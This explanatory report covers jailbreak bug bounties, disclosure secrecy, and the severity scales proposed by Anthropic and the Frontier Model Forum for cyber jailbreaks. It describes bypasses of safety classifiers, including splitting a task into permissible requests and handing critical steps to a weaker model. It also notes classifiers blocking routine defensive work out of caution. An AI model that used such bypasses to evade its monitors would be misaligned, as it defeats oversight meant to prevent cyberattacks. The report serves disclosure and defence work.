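Under OpenAI's stated threshold, a small difference in reliability can reduce the award from $7,500 to nothing. Unreliability has less effect on a CVSS score, because a change to Attack Requirements lowers the score a little or not at all.

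### Ordinary security flaws and Bugcrowd's priorities

OpenAI pays far more for conventional flaws. Since November 2026, it has offered a base award of up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The midpoints of the award ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average.

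Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how a $100,000 award can rise to $171,925. A flaw in a recently launched feature multiplies the award by 1.30, and a high-quality report multiplies it by 1.15. The researcher's loyalty tier accounts for the rest, so the highest tier must multiply it by another 1.15. Together these multipliers add 72 per cent, though none of them depends on how severe the flaw is.

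Under these ranges, a universal biological jailbreak ($50,000) is worth more than an ordinary critical flaw and half as much as an exceptional one. Reporting a conventional flaw in ChatGPT that lets an attacker read a user's private messages can earn $100,000, while reporting a way to get them by hijacking the user's agent can earn $7,500. Some of the gap may be fair, since a conventional flaw can expose every account at once. But before the increase, a security firm called Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a conventional flaw that let outsiders read private chats.

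OpenAI's safety and security teams may move a report between their programmes, so a researcher's reward can depend heavily on which team takes it.

Anthropic's bounty for ordinary flaws also excludes jailbreaks. In the policy it published on HackerOne in May 2026, Anthropic asks for steps that reproduce the problem but sets no success rate. It pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. A similar rule could also help with duplicate jailbreaks, although finding the cause is much harder in a model than in code.

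OpenAI runs its Safety Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne with its own rating scheme. The Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, which Bugcrowd (2024) has maintained since 2016, lists common flaws with a baseline priority for each, from P1 (the most urgent) to P5. An analyst looks up the type of flaw and starts from that priority. The taxonomy is closer to Microsoft's table than to CVSS because the starting point depends on the type of flaw, not a calculation. Bugcrowd also has a tool that converts between the taxonomy and CVSS.

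In December 2023, Bugcrowd added its first entries for language models, partly inspired by an OWASP list of the ten main risks in such applications. *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* (Bugcrowd, 2023) introduces the new category, which includes prompt injection, unsafe handling of model output, poisoned training data, and agents with excessive permissions.

A baseline works well if flaws of one type do similar damage, but the damage from prompt injections varies widely. One makes a chatbot talk like a pirate and another empties a mailbox, yet a list that sorts by type gives both the same baseline. Bugcrowd seems to have run into this problem. In its change log, Bugcrowd (2023) marks the priority of prompt injections that use up a service's resources as "varies", which leaves the rating to whoever reads the report.

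Priority also differs from severity, since a team may reasonably fix a moderate flaw first if the fix takes five minutes. Bugcrowd treats the two as nearly the same by converting priorities to CVSS scores.

### The dispute over secrecy and grading

Most AI companies offer nothing comparable for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) looked at companies on a list of 264 vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI security in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 71 per cent of the cases studied, but companies seldom accepted jailbreaks.

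*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that do pay, for accepting only approved applicants, silencing them with NDAs, and grading their work on rubrics that outsiders can't see. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He says that labs listen to him but, even with his contacts, "contest severity" and decide alone when to fix a problem.

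They attribute this to incentives. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting that somebody found a universal jailbreak is embarrassing, and the same company decides whether the jailbreak counts as universal. This is a real conflict of interest, but it is unclear how often it changes a rating. The evidence so far is the experience of a few researchers, partly because the NDAs keep disputed cases private. The NDAs also somewhat weaken the incentive to underrate jailbreaks, because a company that can keep a jailbreak secret loses less by grading it honestly and paying for it.

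Both companies require more secrecy about jailbreaks than about conventional flaws. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may not discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, and OpenAI's NDA for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and messages. For conventional flaws, Anthropic supports publication once it and the researcher agree on timing, and promises never to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other companies. OpenAI publishes entries for conventional flaws in the public vulnerability catalogue and credits the finder on request.

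Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak too early could help somebody build a weapon. They want NDAs to cover the prompts and the harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a waiting period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other developers, because a technique that works on one company's model often works on another's, and the current terms don't clearly allow researchers to share it. This seems right to the extent that the secrecy is for safety, since a general description of a fixed jailbreak gives an attacker little help and other developers need to know about a technique to block it.

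Anthropic has looser terms for cyber jailbreaks, accepting reports from anyone through HackerOne without requiring an NDA, though it doesn't pay for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms to political pressure after the US government reportedly had access to Claude Fable 5 suspended over its cyber capabilities. Another possible explanation is that biological information is more dangerous to leak, since a company can patch software after an attack technique gets out.

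Critics also object to the low payouts of OpenAI's public programme. When the Effective Altruism Forum post appeared, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been keeping its costs down. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a public record of the reports OpenAI rejects.

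Researchers who stay outside the programmes have few good options. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply. Labs may have a legal reason to keep quiet, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it later. Being in touch with a lab may not lead to a fix either. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item, relays a researcher's claim that a jailbreak still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it as resolved.

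OpenAI excludes harmful content from its public programme because it says such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google's position is similar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. One complaint in the forum post was that the GPT-5.5 biological bounty would last only about three months. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent and doubled the award, but applicants still need approval and must sign an NDA.

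Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each developer to publish a grading rubric detailed enough for a biologist or a security expert to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off and the case would appear in published statistics. Later they would like an independent clearinghouse to do the grading, modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks and assess their severity. Either arrangement would take the decision away from the company with the most to lose, but the graders would still need an agreed scale and access to the prompts and harmful answers that the NDAs now keep inside the labs.

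## Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after the US government restricted two of the company's models over a bypass Anthropic considered minor. The models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June and are the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. The company offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

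Fable 5 went on general release with extra protection, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. When they block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks when the classifiers were working.

### The dispute over Fable 5

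Researchers at Amazon got past the classifiers and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on both models, requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

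Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. It called the finding a borderline case, in which Fable 5 did routine defensive work that the classifiers normally block out of caution.

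Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped establish bug bounties, says she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the controls, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says the researchers asked Fable to help find and patch bugs. Fable refused one request about deliberately insecure code, then complied with a request to fix it, and the researchers did the remaining steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended". Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

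Moussouris signed an open letter asking the Secretary of Commerce to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. More than a hundred security experts called for the same thing. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, but Anthropic showed her the report, and few other outsiders can check her reading of it.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, notes that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, at roughly $13 billion, and its main infrastructure provider, but also sells access to competing models. These ties don't show that Amazon's report was wrong, but they are a reason to rate the finding in a way that doesn't depend on who is describing it.

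Anthropic said the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, so developers didn't know which findings to deal with first and governments didn't know when to act. It said other areas of security already had one, such as CVSS.

Some private scales did exist. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes one from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illicit drugs and chemical weapons. That scale wouldn't have settled the argument about Fable 5, because the two sides agreed on what the model had produced but not on whether it mattered.

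### What the four axes measure

Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in early July. Its partners include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report started the dispute. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that yields help with a chemical weapon or a trick that reveals Claude's system prompt has no CJS rating.

An analyst scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets. Discoverability and ease of weaponization describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a problem in the real world.

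| Axis | What the analyst judges | Scores lowest | Scores highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | It adds nothing | Its output matches a domain expert's, or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
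| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

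Anthropic's draft scale separates two kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, and the analyst asks whether the output would help a professional or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes a specialist weeks of careful prompting, but then produces attacks that professionals couldn't write themselves, scores high for gain and low for ease. A jailbreak that anyone can use scores high for ease, but low for gain if it yields only what a beginner's hacking course would teach.

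Unreliability can lower either of these scores. If the model keeps refusing and the attacker has to try again, the jailbreak loses points for ease of weaponization. If the model always answers but most of its answers don't work, the jailbreak loses points for capability gain, because the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the good ones. The distinction is sensible because anyone can recognize a refusal, whereas a beginner may not be able to tell a working exploit from a broken one. OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents instead excludes any technique that works less than half the time.

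CVSS analysts assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly, but under the CJS draft they would have to judge whether the attacker is likely to discover it. Discoverability concerns likelihood, so the two halves of the draft correspond roughly to severity and likelihood, which the final rating combines.

### From points to a CJS level

Capability gain is worth up to 4 points. Press reports give the other three axes a maximum of 2 each, which would make the highest total 10. A 2-point maximum for discoverability fits the three steps that Mitchell (2026) describes in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*: the technique is already public, a standard red team could find it, or finding it takes specialist work and the reporter keeps it confidential.

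The analyst adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). If capability gain is zero, the analyst stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0. Otherwise, the calculated level may be raised as a matter of discretion but not lowered.

Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may have produced a single output dangerous enough to justify a higher level, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may become more severe when combined with other unresolved findings.

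Mitchell reports that Anthropic's examples of CJS-4, the highest rating, include a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. An example of CJS-0, the lowest rating, is a harmless demonstration of SQL injection taken from common tutorials.

The difficult cases are in the middle, because very different jailbreaks can have similar totals. The invented scores below illustrate this, using the reported maximum scores.

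| Invented jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives experts a severe new attack on one target, after weeks of prompting, and only a trusted reporter knows it | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives beginners slight help with many tasks, from one prompt posted on a forum | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Gives nobody anything beyond free tools, from one prompt posted on a forum | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |

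Unless somebody uses discretion, the beginners' jailbreak will end up in the same band as the experts' one or a higher one, wherever the cut-offs between bands fall. That order is defensible for deciding which to deal with today, since people on the forum are already using the beginners' technique, but it is a poor guide to which would do more damage if attackers had both.

Reviewers can use their discretion to raise a jailbreak's level but not to lower it. A reviewer could raise the level of the experts' jailbreak if its 4 points seemed too few, but would have to accept the other's level even if 7 points seemed too many. This is probably the right choice for a safety scale, because a developer under commercial pressure would rather lower a rating than raise one, and the floor prevents that once the axes are scored.

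It isn't clear whether discretion can also be used to raise a CJS-0 rating. Anthropic says that scoring stops at zero gain and that the final level may be higher than the calculated one, but it doesn't say which rule takes priority.

### How the exponential bands work

Anthropic intends the bands to be exponential, so that each level is "several times" more serious than the one below. A team that accepts this should normally deal with one CJS-3 before two CJS-2s.

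Adding up points makes more sense on this scale than it did in AIVSS. Suppose the harm a jailbreak does is roughly the help it gives on each task, multiplied by the number of tasks and the number of people able to use it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, so adding the points would be correct if the points on each axis stood for logarithms. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit".

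The stopping rule also fits this reading. Multiplying by zero would make the whole score zero, but the draft adds points, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing could still score up to 6 points for being broad, easy and public. The draft therefore needs a separate rule to bring it down to CJS-0.

For the arithmetic to hold, though, a point has to multiply the harm by the same amount on every axis, and nobody has shown that it does. Anthropic doesn't put a number on "several" either. Say that each band is three times as serious as the last. The ten possible totals from 1 to 10 share four bands, or about 2.5 points to a band, so one point multiplies the harm by about 1.55 (the 2.5th root of 3). Then:

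- Going from a slight gain (1) to expert-level help (4) adds 3 points and multiplies the harm by 1.55³, or about 3.7.
- Going from a secret that one trusted person keeps (0) to a public post (2) multiplies it by 1.55², or about 2.4.

Both figures look much too small. A jailbreak that speeds up professional attackers is surely more than four times as bad as one that slightly helps beginners, and publication can multiply the number of potential users by thousands. If each band were ten times as serious as the last, the figure would be about 16 for capability gain, which is more plausible, and about 6 for publication, which is still low.

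Anthropic also doesn't specify what is several times greater at each higher level. It could be money lost, systems broken into, or the expected number of victims. Until somebody compares the levels with actual damage, the exponential claim is better understood as guidance on how much more effort a higher level deserves than as a measurement.

### Log4Shell and a baseline that moves

Anthropic's clearest example of capability gain uses Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging component Log4j. The flaw, made public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on affected servers. It scores 10.0 under CVSS 3.1, the maximum.

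In three of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, but the severity rating differs. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw, and they rate the jailbreak as severe. The third is set in the present, when Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Suppose the technique finds only Log4Shell, so it scores 0 for breadth. Suppose also that it takes a single prompt and that only a trusted reporter knows about it.

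| When | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021, kept secret | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 points |
| December 2021, posted online | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 points |
| Today, posted online | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |

In 2021 a reviewer could also have raised the level, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is the kind of output Anthropic lists as a reason to do so. Today the score drops to zero, even though the technique is as broad, easy and public as in the second row.

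Log4Shell's CVSS Base score doesn't change as scanners improve, because FIRST designed the score to exclude anything that varies with time. A CJS level can go up when a technique leaks and down when other tools catch up, so it means little without the date of the assessment. The two scores also measure different things. Log4Shell is still a severe flaw on any unpatched server, but a model that points it out no longer gives users much help beyond what other tools provide.

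Measuring against a moving baseline makes practical sense because a fixed list of dangerous abilities would soon be full of things anybody can do. Defenders use the same abilities as attackers, so blocking a model from finding what every scanner finds hurts defenders and hardly slows attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a related point, that an advanced capability today may become a common defensive practice later.

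But because the baseline moves, a jailbreak can also become less severe without anyone fixing it. If a company releases a powerful model without safeguards, attackers no longer need to jailbreak its competitors' models to get the same help, and jailbreaks of those models drop toward CJS-0. The lower ratings are correct about what each jailbreak adds, but no CJS level records that attackers as a group are better equipped than before.

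Scores can understate gradual progress. If each of ten releases is slightly better at attacking software than the last, an assessor who compares each jailbroken model with its public predecessor will find a small gain every time and perhaps never give more than 1 or 2 points. The tenth model might still be able to do things that would have scored 4 against the tools available when the first came out. A second comparison, against the tools available on a fixed date, would show this, but it would also give people another number to argue about.

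### Who measures capability gain, and against what

The baseline is the most important part of the draft and the hardest to measure. Anthropic describes it as the tools and information an attacker already has, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit frameworks and other public resources. Its June post adds weaker AI models, but its description of the axis doesn't name any models or give a test for comparing them.

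The assessor therefore has to make several choices, any of which can change the answer. A weaker model may find a flaw when given the right file but not when it has to search a whole program. It may succeed once in fifty tries where the jailbroken model succeeds every time. It may also have its own safeguards, so getting the same help from it would take another jailbreak. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that weaker models reached the same results but doesn't publish the prompts, the number of tries or the time each model took.

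According to Mitchell, a technique can be severe under the draft if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs, even when the result is available elsewhere. For example, a jailbroken model that completes a task in an hour may still offer a gain over a weaker model that takes a week.

A developer also partly sets its own baseline. Of the eight models that Anthropic lists as matching the exploit demonstration, five are its own: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and three versions of Opus. The others are two from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7. This isn't a problem in June's case, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 also matched the rest of the finding. In general, though, a company's own releases make later jailbreaks look less severe.

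Human experts could judge the gain instead, but they may not agree. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. They gave estimates before and after discussing contested points, and some were much more confident than others. Choosing a whole number from 0 to 4 is easier than making such detailed estimates. But the draft makes the difference between 0 and 1 matter much more than any other, and a hesitant assessor could reasonably choose either.

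### Would the June finding have scored zero?

If Anthropic's account is right and weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, then the capability gain was zero. Scoring stops at that point, and the finding that led to export controls rates CJS-0.

Anthropic wasn't quite as definite in its post of 30 June, where it said that the score for capability gain "will be low" if widely available tools can reach the same capability. In the July draft, a gain of 0 ends the scoring, but a gain of 1 doesn't. The difference is large for this finding, because with a gain of 1 the total would be between 4 and 7 out of 10. The bypass worked on a number of vulnerabilities, so breadth would be 1 or 2, and it was so easy that discoverability would be 2. Ease of weaponization is harder to judge because the researchers needed further manual steps, and it could be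 anywhere from 0 to 2.

So if two assessors disagreed by a single point, one could rate the June finding Informational and the other could put it near the middle of the scale. The government might have been one of those assessors. With the draft, both sides would at least have known to argue about whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything that GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 didn't.

The evidence for zero gain has a weakness. Amazon's researchers worked on deliberately insecure code, and Resilient Cyber says they used repositories with publicly known vulnerabilities. If a task is easy enough for Haiku 4.5, every stronger model will also pass it, so the result can't show whether the bypass would have given access to more of Fable's ability on harder code. A more informative test would try the same bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If the classifiers stopped it there, the gain was zero.

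Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities and reached only into the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. That may well be true, but in the post Anthropic supports the claim with the comparison on Amazon's examples and doesn't describe a test on harder ones.

The demonstration code also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work. In its July draft, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can find as "low-risk dual use" and fixing code as "benign use", but it classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which it means to block for ordinary users. The demonstration code showed how to exploit one flaw, so it seems closer to exploit development, even though any model could have written it. A jailbreak can therefore unblock something the developer means to forbid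 and still be rated CJS-0.

In practice, Anthropic treated the finding as more than informational. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and accepted that this would interrupt more people doing ordinary coding and debugging. This made sense as a way to get the controls lifted, but it was out of proportion to the severity of a CJS-0.

Anthropic later loosened its restrictions. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also permits it to write inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability. Most of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 in June no longer requires a bypass, so there would be little left to rate. What the developer decides to block determines whether there is a jailbreak to rate, and its severity under CJS then depends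 on what other tools can do.

### When the developer rates its own model

Anthropic reviews the cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that researchers report through HackerOne. It stands to lose sales if a finding is serious, and in June it had to suspend its two newest models. The floor rule limits what it can do after the scoring, but a developer that wanted a low rating could get one without breaking that rule by finding that the capability gain was zero.

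The September system card shows how this judgement works in practice. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards, with more than 6,500 requests. Its tasks involved reproducing exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks, and Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts:

- In one, Fable 5.1 had found and patched a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows.
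- In six, the testers had split the task into requests that were each permissible, and they got no working exploit.
- In the other four, they had done the same and did get an exploit, but only by having a weaker model complete the critical steps.

Anthropic adds that it expects weaker models to produce comparable results by themselves. The capability gain depends on this claim, which Anthropic tested in June but only stated as an expectation in September. The expectation is reasonable because weaker models did the dangerous part of the work, but a tester who thought Fable's contribution was essential would have no result to check.

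The system card doesn't give CJS levels for any of the 11 candidates. It uses the four axes to describe a critical jailbreak as one that is universal and easy to discover and weaponize, on a model that offers high uplift. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of such a jailbreak in Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. That statement covers only the top of the scale, so it doesn't show whether anyone has found a CJS-3.

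Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects to AI companies owning the scale that others use to judge their models. Its author, who discloses that he is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project, would prefer that a body such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance own it. Software companies score their own flaws under CVSS, but they didn't write its rules alone. NVD also publishes CVSS scores, while CJS has no independent second scorer.

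Resilient Cyber also wants the rating to account for where the jailbroken model runs, since a customer service chatbot and an agent that controls live servers present different risks. This objection applies more to the kind of flaws AIVSS rates than to the ones Anthropic has in mind. When an attacker jailbreaks Fable 5 to write an exploit, the target is usually someone else's computer, and the attacker can use the model from anywhere. Deployment matters when the model itself has access that an attacker could abuse, and the CJS axes don't cover that.

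Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the June jailbreak was minor at most, but is suspicious of Anthropic's motives for writing the rules. It suggests that a standard based on Anthropic's groundwork could lock other companies in, and doubts that Chinese developers would follow it. If they didn't, companies that adopted the scale would also be affected, because a capable Chinese model with weak safeguards becomes part of the baseline for rating everyone's jailbreaks.

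For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple a power grid or banking system, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. None of the scale's four axes covers whether an attack is under way, though CVSS has a metric for this, so an assessor would have to use discretion to account for it.

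Techzine also noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of partners. If only some of the leading developers use a scale, a government can't use it to judge whether a jailbreak of ChatGPT is worse than one of Claude. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes both OpenAI and Anthropic, later produced a joint framework.

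## The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in early November 2026, about four months after Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks (CJS). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the written testimony of the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee in June. The framework therefore has OpenAI's backing, which Anthropic's draft did not have.

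The Forum wants a common scale that any developer's patching team can use. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it does not rate a jailbreak that yields help with a chemical weapon. The lack of a rating does not mean that the jailbreak is low in severity.

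### The four components

An assessor gives a jailbreak four grades, each from 0 to 3. Two make up severity, meaning how serious the technique is, and two make up likelihood, meaning how easy it is to find and use. Capability scope is the Forum's name for breadth, ease of deployment corresponds to ease of weaponization, and ease of discovery corresponds to discoverability. Tom's Hardware describes the ends of each scale:

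| Component | Part of | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Severity | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model is about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | It works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it to others | It works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of attack |
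| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | A person with a lot of expertise has to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort and get an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Finding it takes very heavy spending on computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Many real jailbreaks will fall between these ends, at 1 or 2, where assessors have the most room to disagree.

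The two ends of the capability gain scale have different baselines. For a 0, the jailbroken model is compared with everything else an attacker could use, including services sold on the black market. For a 3, it is compared with the same model without its safeguards. If somebody completely jailbreaks a small model that is no better at hacking than free software, the model does everything it could do without safeguards, which suggests a 3, but the attacker has gained nothing, which suggests a 0. The right score is presumably 0, because the Forum's scale is for jailbreaks that take an attacker beyond what is already available.

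Jailbreaks of a model slightly better than the free alternatives are harder to rate. A complete jailbreak gives the attacker all of the model's ability, but that is only a small improvement on the free alternatives. If the jailbreak still gets a 3, it ties with a complete jailbreak of the most powerful model on the market and outranks a partial jailbreak of that model, which might help an attacker far more. This matters because the scale is meant to compare jailbreaks across companies. In July, Anthropic avoided the problem by tying its top score to how much the output helps experts.

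Despite the word "universal", a technique can get the top grade for scope, a 3, by unlocking just two unrelated categories, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A technique that unlocks every kind of cyberattack gets the same grade. Kumari describes scope a little differently, as how "broad or powerful" the unlocked capability is. Including power in scope would count it twice, because capability gain already covers it.

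How easy a jailbreak is to discover depends partly on how good attackers' methods are at the time. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, a result from January 2026. In February the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two figures are for different companies' safeguards, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the new method alone. Even so, a technique that only a well-funded laboratory could find in January might have deserved a higher grade by the summer.

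Some universal jailbreaks are much easier to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. If those techniques work on cyber tasks, nearly all of the jailbreaks would get a 3 for scope and a high grade for discovery. Only capability gain and ease of deployment could then distinguish them, and jailbreaks of the same model often give similar capability gains.

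### From grades to a rating

The final rating is the sum of the severity and likelihood scores and runs from Low to Critical. The Forum considers capability gain the most important component, so gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. These limits prevent a jailbreak that gives attackers very little from being rated Critical because it is broad, easy and public, or one that gives them a great deal from being rated Low because it is narrow or hard to find.

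A worked example shows why the limits are needed. The cut-offs here are invented for illustration and are not the Forum's:

- Each half is the sum of its two grades, so the total runs up to 12. A total of 1 to 3 is Low, 4 to 6 is Medium, 7 to 9 is High and 10 to 12 is Critical.
- A gain of 1 allows only Low or Medium, a gain of 2 only Medium or High, and a gain of 3 only High or Critical.

The jailbreaks are invented too.

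| Invented jailbreak | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total | By total alone | With the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives experts the model's full ability against one industrial controller, after costly preparation and with constant steering | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Low | High |
| Gives beginners slight help with finding flaws and writing malware, from a public prompt | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Critical | Medium |
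| Speeds up skilled attackers on a few related tasks, with some steering, and is fairly easy to find | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Medium | Medium |

For the industrial controller jailbreak, severity is 3 + 0 = 3 and likelihood is 0 + 0 = 0. The total of 3 would be Low, but a gain of 3 raises the rating to High. For the beginners' prompt, severity is 1 + 3 = 4 and likelihood is 3 + 3 = 6. The total of 10 would be Critical, but a gain of 1 holds the rating at Medium. Without the limits, the beginners' prompt would rank higher even on severity alone, by 4 to 3, because scope counts as much as gain.

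The limits can keep a rating from reflecting a change in likelihood. If somebody posts the industrial controller technique online, its discovery grade goes from 0 to 3 and its total rises from 3 to 6. That total is Medium, but the floor keeps the rating at High, the same as before the leak, although the developer now has much less time. Under the invented rules, the limits override the total in 48 of the 192 possible combinations of grades with a gain of at least 1. In those cases, a small change in likelihood often has no effect on the rating.

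Looser limits would give likelihood more influence but bring back the original problem. If a gain of 3 guaranteed only a Medium rating, and a gain of 1 allowed anything up to High, the industrial controller jailbreak would be Medium and the beginners' prompt High. Their order depends on how tight the limits are, so people commenting on the framework should probably examine the limits as closely as the wording of the grades.

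### What a zero means

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops working. A jailbreak that gets a model to run one has a capability gain of 0, because an attacker can buy the same service on the black market or use a model with weaker safeguards. The grade would be higher if the jailbreak led to a better attack than the attacker could buy.

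A jailbreak rated 0 can still be harmful, and the Forum says developers should deal with it through their usual practices, such as platform policies and standard cybersecurity ratings. For example, Anthropic's July post lists denial of service among the "prohibited use" actions that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block in every case. A jailbreak can therefore defeat one of a developer's strictest rules and still have no capability gain.

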